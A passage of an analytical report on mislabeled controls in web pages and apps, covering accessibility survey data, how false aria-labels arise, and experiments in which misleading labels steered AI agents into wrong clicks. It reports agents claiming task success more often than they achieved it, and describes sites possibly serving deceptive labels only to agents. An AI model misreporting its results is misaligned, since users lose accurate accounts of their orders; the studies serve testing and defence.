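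These surveys provide little data on the pages where a mistake would do the most harm, such as checkouts and account pages. WebAIM tests home pages, and WCAG Repair covered an average of two pages per site, mostly near the top of the site. A user has to add something to a basket to reach a checkout and sign in to reach an account page. Davies notes that Shopify and WooCommerce have both invested in accessible checkouts, so checkouts may be more accessible than the pages that lead to them.

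### Do ARIA attributes cause errors?

Home pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 errors in 2026, and pages without it averaged 42. The comparison matters here because ARIA is the usual way to give a control a name that differs from its visible text. It is poor evidence that adding ARIA attributes makes a page worse, though Search Engine Journal reads it that way.

Pages with ARIA tend to be bigger and more complicated, as WebAIM noted when it reported a similar gap in 2025, and bigger pages have more places for errors. If both kinds of page had the same number of errors per element, ARIA pages would need about 41% more elements to produce the 2026 gap. Groups of sites can differ by that much. In 2025, the home pages of the 100,000 most popular sites had 45% more elements than those of the 100,000 least popular in the sample.

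Low-contrast text gives another reason to doubt that ARIA causes the extra errors on pages that use it. In 2025, pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors and pages without it averaged 27, a gap of 30, and 79.4% of pages used ARIA. The average page had 21.4 errors that were not low-contrast text. If the whole gap consisted of such errors, ARIA pages would have added 0.794 × 30, or about 24, to that average, which is more than the 21.4 found. So the ARIA pages must also have had more low-contrast text. ARIA attributes don't set a page's colours, so at least that part of the gap has some other cause, such as page size.

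The gap in errors between pages with and without ARIA also shrank to 17 in 2026, while ARIA use rose from about 106 to more than 133 attributes per page. If each attribute added errors, we would expect the gap to grow, although the pages without ARIA may have changed too.

Nor can the comparison show how often ARIA puts a false name in the tree, because WAVE's error count consists mostly of other things.

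### Android apps and agent benchmarks

Android apps have the same problem, and the best measurement of it covers data that researchers use to train and test agents. Android developers label an element that has no text with a content description, which serves as its accessible name. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* covers 17,373,614 elements from two collections of recorded app screens, Rico (2017) and AndroidControl (2024). AndroidControl records people carrying out tasks on a phone and saves the accessibility tree at every step.

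The study counts an element as needing a description if it is visible, has no text of its own, and is either an image or something a user can operate. Of the 1.46 million such elements in AndroidControl, 57.27% had a description, compared with 17.74% in Rico. According to the study, the difference should not be read as progress, because the two collections cover different apps and were captured differently.

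In AndroidControl, 72.26% of the buttons that needed a description had one, compared with only 27.21% of the input controls, which include text fields, checkboxes and switches. Counting the hint text inside a field as a name raises the figure for input controls to 30.99%. The study treats its coverage figures as lower bounds, mainly because some images are decorative and need no description, but this hardly applies to checkboxes. Input controls may also get names from other sources, such as a label next to them, so a screen reader may be able to name more than 27% of them. HTTP Archive's figures show that inputs also lack names more often than buttons on the web.

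In Rico, app ratings did not predict coverage, which was 19.38% in apps rated below 3.5 and 17.61% in apps rated above 4.5.

AndroidControl also records where people tapped, so the researchers could compare the elements people used with the others on the same screens. Among tappable graphics without text, such as a gear icon, about 70% of those that people tapped had a description, compared with about 61% of the rest, a difference of 9.0 points. Roughly 5.5 points arose because people did more of their tapping on screens with well-described graphics, and 3.5 because they tapped the better-described graphics on a given screen. For clickable elements of every kind, the difference was 3.3 points. Among all elements that needed a description, the tapped ones had one less often, by 2.7 points, but this comparison is uneven because most of the tapped elements were clickable and most of the rest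 were pictures that do nothing.

A benchmark that takes its tasks from these recordings may overstate an agent's ability, because the icons the agent has to press are better described than the icons around them. The effect is probably small. For example, an agent that picked the right icon 90% of the time when the icon had a description and 50% of the time when it didn't would succeed on 78% of the icons that people tapped and about 74% of the others.

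Even that assumes that agents in ordinary use will need the icons that people in the recordings didn't tap, and they may not. People tapped the icons their tasks required. If agents have similar tasks, they would need the same icons, and the benchmark would be fair. According to the study, its data can't show whether agents will need the other icons.

It advises benchmark designers to report success separately for targets with and without descriptions, which is useful in either case. An agent that found the right icon 78% of the time, whether or not the icon had a description, would get the same total as the imaginary agent above but would be a much better choice for a badly labeled app.

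The study also checked whether poor labeling made the recorded tasks longer, but found no relation between the number of steps and the share of elements with descriptions on the app's first screen. The people in the recordings were not relying on the descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about agents that do.

### What automated counts miss

WAVE's test for empty buttons checks only that a button has a name, so it would pass the checkout page's grey button, which is named "Continue", and the swapped Save and Cancel buttons. Suppose a developer gave the name "Continue" to all forty unnamed icon buttons on a site. The count of empty buttons would fall to zero and the site's accessibility score would improve, but the tree would now be wrong about nearly all of them. A drop in missing labels is an improvement only if the new labels are accurate, which the count doesn't measure.

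HTTP Archive cites a comparison from the UK government's digital team in which every popular automated tool found fewer than half of the accessibility errors. The errors they missed were not necessarily false labels. Many accessibility requirements have no automated test, and it also takes a person to find keyboard traps and illogical reading orders.

Vague labels are easier to count than false ones because a program can search for known phrases. In 2025, WebAIM found link text such as "click here", "more" or "continue" on 13.7% of home pages, with an average of 6.8 such links per affected page. HTTP Archive found that about 8.5% of alt texts end in a file extension such as .jpg, which usually means a publishing tool inserted the file name. In AndroidControl, 1.95% of descriptions were placeholders, such as "image", a bare number or the element's internal identifier.

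These are minimum figures, because a list of phrases catches only the wordings it includes. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* states that its own list will miss a description "that is fluent but wrong". WebAIM's category of questionable alt text doesn't measure false alt text, for the same reason. According to Lancaster and Cutmore, more than one image in four had missing, repetitive or questionable alt text in 2026. WebAIM's examples of repetitive or questionable alt text are words like "graphic", file names, and text that repeats what is next to the image, so a photograph of a red kettle with the alt text "Blue enamel kettle" would count as correctly described.

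### The nearest measures of false labels

Davies comes closest to measuring contradictory labels on a large sample. On 28% of the 59,400 product pages, at least one button, link or field had a name for assistive software that differed from the one on the screen. Davies's description of this problem matches the experimental axe-core check that Deque University lists.

The share of shop pages with false labels could be higher or lower than 28%, because any count of Label in Name failures includes harmless differences and leaves out false names that contain the visible word, such as "Cancel gift wrap". The harmless differences may be common in shops. A button that reads "Add to cart" but is named "Add blue kettle to cart" would fail, yet that name is more useful to an agent than the visible text, since a page of search results might have thirty buttons that all read "Add to cart".

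The 28% figure is also a share of pages, and the share of controls must be far smaller. For illustration, if every product page had 100 links, buttons and fields, and each affected page had one mismatch, 0.28% of controls would have a mismatched name. With five mismatches per affected page, it would be 1.4%. An unknown fraction of those names would be false in a way that could send an agent to the wrong control.

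HTTP Archive gives no overall rate for this rule, but it lists the most common accessibility errors on sites built with particular publishing systems. Mismatched names ranked fourth on Squarespace and in the top five on Adobe Experience Manager, which large companies use. Sites on both systems do comparatively well on accessibility overall. These rankings don't show that the sites have more mismatches than average, because an error can reach the top five when other errors are rare. They do suggest that mismatches persist on sites whose owners have fixed many other accessibility problems.

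The data are better on how often a false name could arise. HTTP Archive found that 28% of buttons on desktop pages and 29% on mobile pages get their name from an aria-label, up four or five points in a year. Most of these are probably icon buttons with good names. But for more than a quarter of buttons, an agent that reads the tree relies on words that most of the site's visitors, and perhaps most of its staff, have never looked at.

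The nearest figure for false roles comes from WebAIM's 2025 report. ARIA menus appeared on 4.5% of home pages, and 35% of them created a barrier because they lacked the markup and behaviour that the menu role requires. The accessibility tree then lists a menu that doesn't work like one. There is no similar figure for false states, such as a ticked box that the tree lists as unticked. A scan that tests a page only as it loads would miss many of these errors, since they may not appear until somebody uses the control.

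For a proper estimate, people would have to take a random sample of controls, compare each one's name with what is on the screen, and press it to see what it does. If one name in 200 were false, a sample of 1,000 controls would contain only about five false names. Researchers could save effort by concentrating on controls that fail the mismatch rule, but they would still have to check some that pass, because a false name such as "Cancel gift wrap" can pass the rule.

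## Why do labels go wrong, and how much of it is intended?

Most false labels probably come from ordinary web development, because developers change what they can see and forget to update text that appears only in the accessibility tree. The studies below found no confirmed case of a site owner writing a false label to mislead someone, but they had few ways to detect one.

### Ordinary causes

Developers assemble pages from ready-made components, such as a button with its styling, script and attributes. A copied component can keep its old aria-label, as the checkout page's grey button did. For *Inaccessible and Deceptive*, Lewis, Martinez and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of them blind or with low vision, about misleading websites. On a dental website one of them used, her screen reader announced both the submit button and the cancel button as "submit". She knew about the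 fault, but it still sometimes misled her. Copying would explain the false label, although the interview doesn't establish how it came about.

A later edit can also make a correct label wrong. Suppose a shop's marketing team changes a button from "Start free trial" to "Buy now" in an editing tool that shows only the visible text. The aria-label is in the code, so it still reads "Start free trial". The same thing can happen within one visit, when a script replaces a play icon with a pause icon but leaves the accessible name as "Play".

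Translation can cause a similar mismatch between the two texts. Many sites keep their visible wording in a file that goes to translators. If a developer typed the aria-label straight into the code, the translators never see it, and a German shop ends up with a button that shows "Abbrechen" but has the name "Cancel". That fails the Label in Name criterion, but the two words mean the same thing, so the name would mislead a language model only if it were also out of date. Scans record mismatches but not their causes, so there are no good figures for how many come from copying, editing or translation.

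Icon buttons have no visible text for the browser to use as a name, so somebody has to write one for each button, and often nobody does. One person Lewis and colleagues interviewed wanted to message her Uber driver, but the app had moved its cancel button and given it the same colour and shape as the message button. Her phone announced it only as "button". She cancelled the ride by accident and paid a fee.

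Third-party widgets spread one developer's mistake across many sites. Many sites, for example, get their cookie notices, the pop-ups that ask permission to track visitors, from suppliers such as OneTrust and TrustArc, and the site's own developers may never look at the code. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) ran Google's Lighthouse on 899 sites before and after their crawler accepted the notice. After acceptance, 96 fewer sites failed the check that compares visible text with accessible names, the largest fall of any check. So on roughly one site in nine, the notice was apparently the only source of the failure. Notices with mismatches were probably more common than that, since a site with other mismatches would still have failed. After acceptance, 97 more sites also had a spacer image without alt text, probably because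 advertisements and trackers had loaded.

These faults last because people usually test a page by looking at it and clicking. A sighted tester clicks the button marked "Cancel", sees the order disappear and moves on without noticing that the button's accessible name is "Continue". An automated test that finds the button by its accessible name would also pass, because it searches for "Continue".

### Code written by AI

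Coding agents, which write and test software from plain-language instructions, also produce mismatched names. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) build 90 websites, split evenly among course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals. The agents used four models at several levels of reasoning effort. Scripts then worked through each site as a user would, while three automated checkers examined the pages.

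All 90 sites had accessibility faults. Label in Name failures appeared on 36 of them, with an average of 8.7 affected elements per site. These failures are mismatches between an element's visible text and its accessible name, and the name is not necessarily false. On one catalogue site, a button showed "EpochHistory, in context" but had the accessible name "Go to course catalog". That name probably describes what the button does, so it would be more useful than the visible text to an agent reading the accessibility tree.

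Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test. Of the 81 coding-agent runs with readable reasoning, 39 mentioned accessibility at least once, but no run included a check for it.

Huq and colleagues then rebuilt 24 of the sites with each of two "Skills", instruction files that a coding agent can consult during a task. One Skill covered accessibility in general, and the other provided scripts for checking colour contrast. The accessibility score in the table is out of 100 and combines the share of elements with faults and the number of different WCAG criteria the site broke.

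| Version of the 24 sites | Mean accessibility score | Mean score for working features | Runs that checked accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Skill | 88.1 | 97.4 | 0 |
| General accessibility Skill | 92.1 | 78.4 | 11 |
| Contrast Skill | 92.6 | 94.3 | 19 |

The general Skill improved 19 sites and made five worse. It also increased Label in Name violations, because in several runs (Huq and colleagues don't say how many) the agents added aria-labels that were more descriptive but left out the visible words. For example, an agent might have labeled a button that showed "Add" as "Put this recipe on Tuesday's plan". That name is clearer to someone listening to the page, but the button wouldn't respond to someone who says "click Add".

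A tree-reading agent would have no trouble with such a label as long as it stayed accurate. But the page now holds two texts instead of one, and a later edit may change only the visible one. The agents built each site from a single set of instructions, so the study doesn't show whether the labels would stay accurate after months of changes.

It also has no human-written sites for comparison. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, made that comparison with two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder. They had each model summarize small blocks of interface code from ten active open-source web projects. A separate copy of the model then wrote new code from the summaries, with no instructions about accessibility. IBM's checker found faults in 42.5% of the elements it could test on the human-written pages, compared with 34.7% for GPT-4o and 34.8% for Qwen. The models did much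 better on colour contrast and alt text but worse on ARIA. Qwen had particular trouble matching names to visible labels, which GPT-4o handled well.

Asking the models to follow accessibility guidelines raised their fault rates to 38.6% for GPT-4o and 37.2% for Qwen. Giving them examples of right and wrong code raised the rates to about 44% or 45%, worse than the human-written pages. Suh and colleagues found that general instructions led the models to add accessibility attributes where they didn't belong. The general Skill had a similar effect on labels in 2026, though it raised overall scores and the 2025 prompts did not. Feedback may explain the difference. Some agents with the Skill ran accessibility checks and could correct what they found. When Suh and colleagues gave their models a report of specific faults to fix, the rates fell to 29.2% and 30.0%.

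Both studies suggest that a model told to improve accessibility may write more names that differ from what the screen shows. Neither measures how many of those names are false. Evidence from live sites is also scarce. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that most tested the models in controlled or narrow settings.

### Telling carelessness from intent

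A careless label contradicts what its control does by accident. A promotional label is worded to sell something, but the control still does what the name says, as with "Add to cart, our best-value kettle". A deceptive label is worded to get the reader to do something they would otherwise refuse. A button named "Continue without insurance" that adds insurance would be deceptive if the shop had intended it, and careless if a developer had mixed up two buttons. The snapshot would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

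Errors that consistently favour the site suggest deception, since careless errors should hurt the site about as often as they help it, while deceptive ones should nearly always help. But this evidence is weaker than it looks when few sites are deceptive, because careless sites can show the same pattern by chance. Suppose 3,200 sites have five false labels each, and 32 of them wrote theirs to deceive while the other 3,168 were careless. All five labels favour the site on the 32 deceptive sites. If each careless error is equally likely to help or hurt, all five also favour the site on about 99 careless ones (3,168 × (1/2)⁵). A site whose errors all favour it would then have only about a one in four chance of being deceptive.

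In practice the chance of deception would be lower, because owners are more likely to find and fix errors that cost them money. Suppose they fix 80% of the harmful errors and 20% of the profitable ones. Four fifths of the remaining errors would then favour the site by accident. All five errors would favour the site on about 1,038 of the 3,168 careless sites (3,168 × 0.8⁵), and the chance of deception would fall to about 3%.

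False labels are also suspicious if they appear only on consequential controls, such as those for payment, cancellation or consent. This could happen innocently, because shops reword their checkout buttons more often than their footer links, and each change is another chance to leave an old label in place. A fair comparison would be with other controls that the site had reworded about as often.

A false label that stays in place after someone clearly reports it is better evidence of intent, and anyone can make such a report. The owner may still just be slow, so it helps to know how quickly the same site fixes faults that lose it sales. Promotional labels would also stay in place, because the owner meant them, so for those it helps to check whether the name is true. Failing to fix a known problem also matters under California's privacy regulations, as Lewis and colleagues quote them. Intent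 doesn't decide whether an interface is a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates its users, but a business that knows about the effect and doesn't remedy it may still be responsible for one, and deliberate ignorance can also count against it.

A false label is hardest to explain as carelessness when the site serves it only to agents, because somebody has to write code that recognizes them. An investigator could check for this by loading the same page several times in an ordinary browser and several times as an agent, then comparing the names. One load of each isn't enough, because many sites try out different wordings on different visitors. A different name on the same button would be stronger evidence of intent than unequal treatment alone. For example, 99 sites refused Clarke and Mehrnezhad's crawler with an error that typically means the site blocks automated visitors, but many sites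 do that for ordinary security reasons. This test would not detect a deceptive label that the site shows to everyone.

### Deceptive labels on live sites

Lewis and colleagues come closest to documenting the problem, since their interviews covered deception and accessibility together. Five of the 16 participants said that the close buttons on advertisements often had no label. Others had signed up for promotions because they couldn't identify a pre-ticked box. On the CVS pharmacy site, one participant could find no way to close an advertisement except by pressing a button that opened a page of snack offers.

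All of these faults favour the site, but most are missing labels rather than false ones. The researchers say they can't be certain of any designer's intent and that poor design is the more likely explanation. The false label on the dental website doesn't suggest a motive either, since a dentist gains nothing when a patient cancels a form by mistake.

Kodandaram, Sunkara and colleagues interviewed 18 blind people for *Detecting Deceptive Dark-Pattern Web Advertisements for Blind Screen-Reader Users* (2023) and found that advertisements often deceived them by blending in with the surrounding content. For instance, an advertisement among search results can sound like another result. Its link may be named accurately and still mislead, because the listener isn't told that somebody paid for it.

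Cookie notices show that many site owners are willing to steer people. Of the 1,002 notices in Clarke and Mehrnezhad's sample that offered a choice, 353 made the accept button more prominent than the alternatives. Descriptive button labels were also less common on notices that broke British consent rules (31%) than on compliant ones (54%).

This correlation is poor evidence of intent. A notice passed the test if any accept or reject button contained a word from a list that included "cookies", "data" and "consent". That rule counts "Consent" as descriptive but not "Accept all", although both are clear enough to an agent. The test also doesn't show whether the reject button had a worse name than the same notice's accept button, which is what a deceptive site owner would want. Neglect could also explain the correlation, since descriptive labels were about half as common on the least popular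 sites (27%) as on the most popular (51%).

In *Access Over Deception*, Pellkvist, Seaborn and Kojima (2026) checked 68 deceptive designs from real websites against WCAG. The guidelines were relevant to three kinds of design: countdown timers, media that plays automatically and hidden information. False accessible names were not among them. But the examples came from places such as Reddit and online galleries of bad design, where people mostly post what they have seen on a screen, so a false aria-label would rarely be posted.

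The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence against small-scale use of deceptive labels. Automated scans can't detect a false label, and a blind customer who ends up with unwanted insurance may assume they pressed the wrong button. If 100 sites used deceptive labels and each had a 1% chance of being found out and reported publicly, the chance of finding no published case would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Experiments that plant labels to steer agents can't settle the question, because they test whether such labels would work, not whether shops use them.

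### Is most mislabeling careless?

Mismatches evidently occur even when no one has a motive to create them. The best support for this comes from the coding agents, which had nothing to sell, yet 40% of their sites had names that didn't match the screen.

Until recently there was also little money in deceiving people through the accessibility tree. A brightly coloured accept button works on nearly every visitor, while a false name affects only those who use assistive software, and poor labeling often drives them away. One person Lewis and colleagues interviewed said he probably wouldn't buy from a site with an inaccessible payment page, and others gave up on tasks or went to a competitor. A shop trying to exploit these customers would have done better to label its pages well and mislead customers at only one or two points, but there is no sign that this was common.

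Most mislabeling is very probably careless, if the term includes missing labels and harmless mismatches, which make up most cases. There is much less evidence that false labels on controls that move money are careless. They are such a small part of the total that nearly all of them could be deceptive and most mislabeling would still be careless.

The incentive to mislabel will grow if tree-reading agents do more of people's shopping. If a shop gets 100,000 orders a month and a false label adds £3 of gift wrap to every order an agent places, the shop takes an extra £3,000 a month when agents place 1% of orders and £90,000 when they place 30%. The shop might not have to plan this. Many shops test several versions of a page and keep the one that sells most, so a version with a profitable labeling mistake could win before anyone had read the label. The mistake would begin as carelessness but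 become harder to excuse once the owner learned why sales had risen.

Agents also make misleading labels riskier for sellers to use. A blind customer usually has no record of what the screen reader announced, but an agent's log can show that it clicked a button named "Continue without insurance" just before insurance appeared in the basket. The customer could use the log to demand a refund, and might not have to prove intent. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers designs on online platforms that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". It is less clear whether a label that misleads only a customer's software would count.

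## What do agents do when a label is missing, vague or false?

When a control's name is missing or vague, an agent has to guess what the control does or take a screenshot. Agents usually act on a false name. In one test, two buttons had misleading ARIA labels, and one agent that was asked to save a document clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs. Whether an agent recovers from such a click depends largely on what the next page shows and whether the site lets it undo the action.

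### Guessing at nameless controls

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive an email, and the toolbar above the message has four icons without names:

```
heading "Invoice from Hill & Sons"
button ref=e41
button ref=e42
button ref=e43
button ref=e44
```

Suppose one button archives a message and another deletes it. An agent that tries buttons in random order until it finds the archive button has a 50% chance of pressing delete first. The chance is the same with forty buttons, because it depends only on which of those two comes first.

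Agents should do better than that, since toolbars follow conventions and a model has seen many of them. If an agent's first choice is right 70% of the time and its other choices are random, it would delete the message before archiving it about 20% of the time. That is still a high error rate for a routine task. A screenshot would probably prevent most of these errors.

With form fields, the agent can often use the text nearby. Some screen readers do this too: according to TinyFish, a web-agent company, the screen reader JAWS infers a missing form label from neighbouring text. The method fails when the text could belong to either of two fields, as in this invented order form:

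```
text: Gift wrap
checkbox ref=e51
text: Delivery insurance
checkbox ref=e52
text: Newsletter
```

Some forms put the label before the box and others put it after. If the labels come before, e51 is the gift wrap box and "Newsletter" belongs to something further down. If they come after, e51 is the insurance box. The spacing on the screen would probably make this clear, but the snapshot omits it. An agent that guesses wrong will tick the wrong box, and may get the rest of the form wrong too, because the same mistake shifts all the labels by one.

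Many fields in phone apps lack descriptions, and *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* describes this as a blind spot that agents inherit if they rely on the accessibility tree alone. Vardanyan favours snapshots but says they are not a universal solution because some sites are poorly labeled.

Vague labels cause similar errors, but the agent has more information to use. Ge and colleagues give the example of a link named "read more" among twenty others. An agent with the full snapshot can usually match the link to the headline above it, and if it picks the wrong one, it can go back, which takes a step or two.

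A vague label is more dangerous on a consequential button. Suppose a pop-up asks "Cancel this order?" with the buttons "OK" and "Cancel". The names match the screen, and an agent that reads the question can work out that "OK" cancels the order. If the question is part of a picture without alt text, the snapshot contains only the two buttons, and "Cancel" looks like the right choice for a user who wants to cancel the order. Ge and colleagues list a related fault, in which a screen reader announces a consent banner only as "dialog", so the listener doesn't know what it is or how to close it.

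### How much do missing labels lower success rates?

The largest reported effect comes from AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility services. In September 2026 it published a study of 1,560 attempts by AI agents at tasks on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility problems, agents completed 31% of tasks before repairs and 96% afterwards, according to the newsletter article *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026). AudioEye's headline figure, a drop of up to 68%, appears to describe the same result, since 31% is 68% below 96%.

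If AudioEye divided the attempts evenly between the sites, and between the faulty and repaired versions, each percentage is based on about 130 attempts, too many for luck to explain a gain of 65 points. But this was the worst of six sites, and the company has an interest in reporting a large gain. Accessibility repairs also cover much more than names, including keyboard access and page structure, so the gain is at best a rough upper limit on what better labels would have achieved on that site.

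Academic experiments find smaller effects, and most of the changes they test don't involve labels. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. At each step, the model received the page's HTML and screenshots of the current page and the two before it. The researchers ran every task on a clean version of the site and on six disturbed versions.

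| Version | What the researchers changed | Average pass rate | Does it concern labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | 54.3% | no |
| Noise | split up text, added hidden decoys, altered attributes, encoded some content | 49.8% | partly |
| Chaos | changed the size, angle and position of elements | 45.8% | no |
| Failure | made 35% of actions fail | 46.1% | no |
| Pop-Up | interrupted the task with pop-ups | 43.0% | no |
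| Remap, explained | made some buttons need a double click, with a notice on the page | 31.3% | no |
| Remap, unexplained | the same, without the notice | 26.2% | no |

Only the Noise version could have affected accessible names. It lowered the average by 4.5 points, with individual models losing between about two and six. That version made four changes, and altering attributes was only one of them, so its effect alone was probably smaller. The models also had screenshots, which would have helped them identify any control that had lost its name, so an agent that read only the accessibility tree might have lost more.

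The people who tried the same tasks completed all of them on every version, and averaged seven steps on both the clean and the Noise sites. The Noise result isn't surprising, since a person looking at the screen wouldn't notice most of the changes.

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), by Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, tests this question less directly than its title suggests. ("CUA" stands for computer-use agent, a program that operates a whole desktop.) The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer, under three conditions. Claude completed 47 tasks (78.3%) with a mouse and keyboard, 25 (41.7%) with only a keyboard, and 17 (28.3%) when it saw the screen through a 150% magnifier. Qwen completed 20% with a mouse and keyboard and none in the other two conditions.

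The researchers call the keyboard-only version the screen-reader condition. A screen reader was running, but the agent couldn't use the screen reader's output or the accessibility tree. It still saw the whole desktop in screenshots, so a missing label would have made little difference. Its success rate fell because it couldn't use the mouse. The study is more useful for its findings on how agents and blind people check their work.

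Both experiments used models from around 2025. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, running six agent programs on GPT-5.5 and a seventh on Claude Opus 4.8. It introduced 42 kinds of disturbance and counted a task as completed if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. Misleading, ambiguous or contradictory content lowered the completion rate by 26.7% relative to clean pages, compared with 16.0% for changes in appearance. This category doesn't test accessible names either, but the result suggests that newer models still have trouble when a page's content is unclear.

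None of these four studies ran the cleaner experiment of taking a page that an agent can already use, deleting the names of some controls, and changing nothing else. It seems safe to conclude that missing labels hurt tree-reading agents, since an agent can only guess between identical lines, but the size of the effect on ordinary sites is very uncertain.

### Tests of false labels

*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a series of tests by MERJ, a company that sells a service for monitoring what agents do on websites. MERJ ran several models repeatedly on 100 test pages it had built, then moved on to live sites. On one test page, it deliberately gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels. When asked to save the document, one agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs.

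The agent failed in all 25 runs, as we would expect from an agent that reads the tree if MERJ swapped the two labels, as on the address form with the Save and Cancel buttons. An agent choosing at random between two buttons would have about a 1 in 33 million chance of picking the wrong one 25 times in a row, so something about the page, most likely the labels, affected this agent's choices. Its true failure rate on that page is probably at least 89%.

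However, the result covers one agent on one page, and repeating the run doesn't show what other agents would do. The word "first" also means the agent may have noticed the problem and saved the document on a later click. Zecchini warns that the findings apply to particular versions of the models. MERJ began the research in November 2025 and saw agents' behaviour change materially as new models came out, so an agent that failed a test in December might pass it now. A company that sells monitoring also has a reason to lead with its most striking failure.

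Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a larger scale in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*. They used MiniWoB++, a set of small scripted web tasks in a real browser, and AndroidWorld, an emulated phone with ordinary apps. The agent had to click the element with a particular label. The researchers swapped that element's text with another element's in the structured list the agent received but left the screen unchanged, so a person looking at it would have had no difficulty.

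When the list was accurate, the three open models tested made errors on at most 5% of trials. When it was false, they clicked the element that the list misnamed on 80% to 100% of trials, and their total error rate was between 91% and 100%. The agents also had a screenshot in both cases. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to the best current models.

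Mismatches found on live websites misled the models much less. The researchers searched 38 sites for elements whose aria-label differed substantially from the visible text, and asked four open models what the page showed. The models answered with the aria-label only 2% to 5% of the time. Most such labels describe a control in different words, and the models could apparently tell a description from the text on the screen.

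The same models were misled more often when the false text was a plausible value for what they were reading. On pages where a clock, price or counter had changed between the capture of the DOM and the screenshot, they gave the outdated value 38% to 88% of the time. This suggests that a button that reads "Save" but is named "Save your delivery address" is unlikely to cause trouble, while a Save button named "Cancel" could mislead an agent as the outdated prices misled the models. The results fit the suspicion that most mismatches in automated scans are harmless. However, the researchers asked the models what a page showed, and an agent has to decide what to click.

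### Why a better model makes the same mistake

A false label can make even a very capable model fail because the information it needs isn't in its input. In the address form example, the snapshot lists one button named "Cancel" and one named "Save" whether or not the labels are swapped, though possibly in a different order. If nothing else in the snapshot differs, a tree-reading agent can't tell the two pages apart, so it must behave the same way on both. If it clicks the button named "Save" with probability *p* when the user wants to save, its first click is right with probability *p* on the correct page and 1 − *p* on the swapped page. A model that always understands the request has *p* = 1, so its first click is always right on the correct page and always wrong on the swapped one.

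Distrusting labels in general would only make things worse. If a fraction *q* of these forms have swapped names, the agent's first click is right with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

Suppose, for illustration, that one form in 200 is swapped. An agent that always follows the name is right 99.5% of the time, while one that follows it 90% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. Always following the name is the better policy as long as fewer than half of the forms are swapped, so we should expect training to produce agents that do it consistently. The 25 failures in MERJ's test may have come from a sensible policy.

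Zhang and colleagues tested a case close to this one. They replaced one piece of text in a page's structure with another from the same page, then gave an OpenAI model the structure without the screenshot. The model gave the false text in 94% of 120 trials. In the other 6%, it gave the text on the screen, perhaps because something else on the page pointed to it or because it picked that text by luck from a list of options.

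### What can reveal a false label

A snapshot often contains more than the two buttons. For example, the button named "Save" might have the description "Your changes will be lost", which the developer wrote separately and got right. A careful model could notice that the description doesn't fit a Save button. It could also notice that the button names conflict with a sentence above the form, such as "Press the button on the left to keep your new address", if the tree lists the buttons in the order they appear on the screen. These clues help only if the developer made just one mistake and the model reads lines it doesn't strictly need.

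A second suspicious label can also help an agent notice an error. The dental website has two buttons named "submit", but a form rarely needs two submit buttons, and most forms have some way to cancel. An agent that reads this snapshot has good reason to think one of the names is wrong, but it can't tell which, so a guess would succeed half the time. The agent would not have this clue if the submit and cancel names were swapped.

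The page after a click gives the most reliable evidence of what an element does, if it shows the result, but some effects may never appear in the accessibility tree. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on making browser agents safer, points out that a hidden form field is absent from the tree but is still sent with the form. A shop could use such a field for something harmless, like a session number, or to add insurance to an order. The agent would find out about the insurance only if the next page listed it.

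### Recovering from a wrong click

Suppose a user asks the agent to change a delivery address from 4 Mill Lane to 9 Park Road, and the form's two names are swapped. The steps below are invented, but each follows from how the form works.

| The agent's action | What the site does | What the next snapshot contains |
|---|---|---|
| Types "9 Park Road" | Updates the field | "9 Park Road" in the address field |
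| Clicks "Save" | Discards the change and closes the form | "Delivery address: 4 Mill Lane" |
| Opens the form and types the address again | Updates the field | "9 Park Road" in the address field |
| Clicks "Save" again | Discards the change again | "Delivery address: 4 Mill Lane" |
| Types the address a third time and clicks "Cancel" | Saves the change | "Delivery address: 9 Park Road" |

The agent loses some time but does no harm. Trying "Save" a second time is reasonable, since failed requests and slow pages are more common than swapped names. The last step is the hardest because the agent has to click a button named "Cancel" to save. The risk is acceptable because the worst outcome is another discarded edit.

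Agents are often bad at this kind of revision. In *StressWeb*, remapped clicks resemble a false label in that a familiar action stops having its usual effect. When the remapping was not explained, agents performed exactly the same action at least twice in a row in 96% of runs, and one agent performed the same action 92 times in a row. Repetition is not always a mistake, and it also occurred in 58.4% of runs on the clean sites. But the increase suggests that many agents kept trying the same click instead of looking for another explanation.

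Suppose the site closes the form and returns to a page headed "My account", which doesn't show the address. The agent has successfully clicked a button named "Save" and seen no sign of trouble, so it will probably tell the user that the address has been changed. The kettle then goes to Mill Lane. Bai and colleagues found that agents claimed success more often than they achieved it even on clean sites, and up to 5.3 times as often when clicks were remapped. In the *A11y-CUA* tests, agents often did everything in a task except the last step, such as pressing "Save" or "Apply". Agents that don't notice they have skipped that step are unlikely to check whether a save worked.

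Zhang and colleagues measured recovery directly by running 62 short web tasks with each of three models. They gave the model false text at the first step and accurate observations after that. On tasks that normally took one click, the models succeeded 41% to 63% of the time. On tasks that took two or more, they recovered from a wrong first click at most 3% of the time. This may partly reflect the tasks, since a wrong click could lead down a branch with no way back. Agents might recover more often on a shopping site with a working back button.

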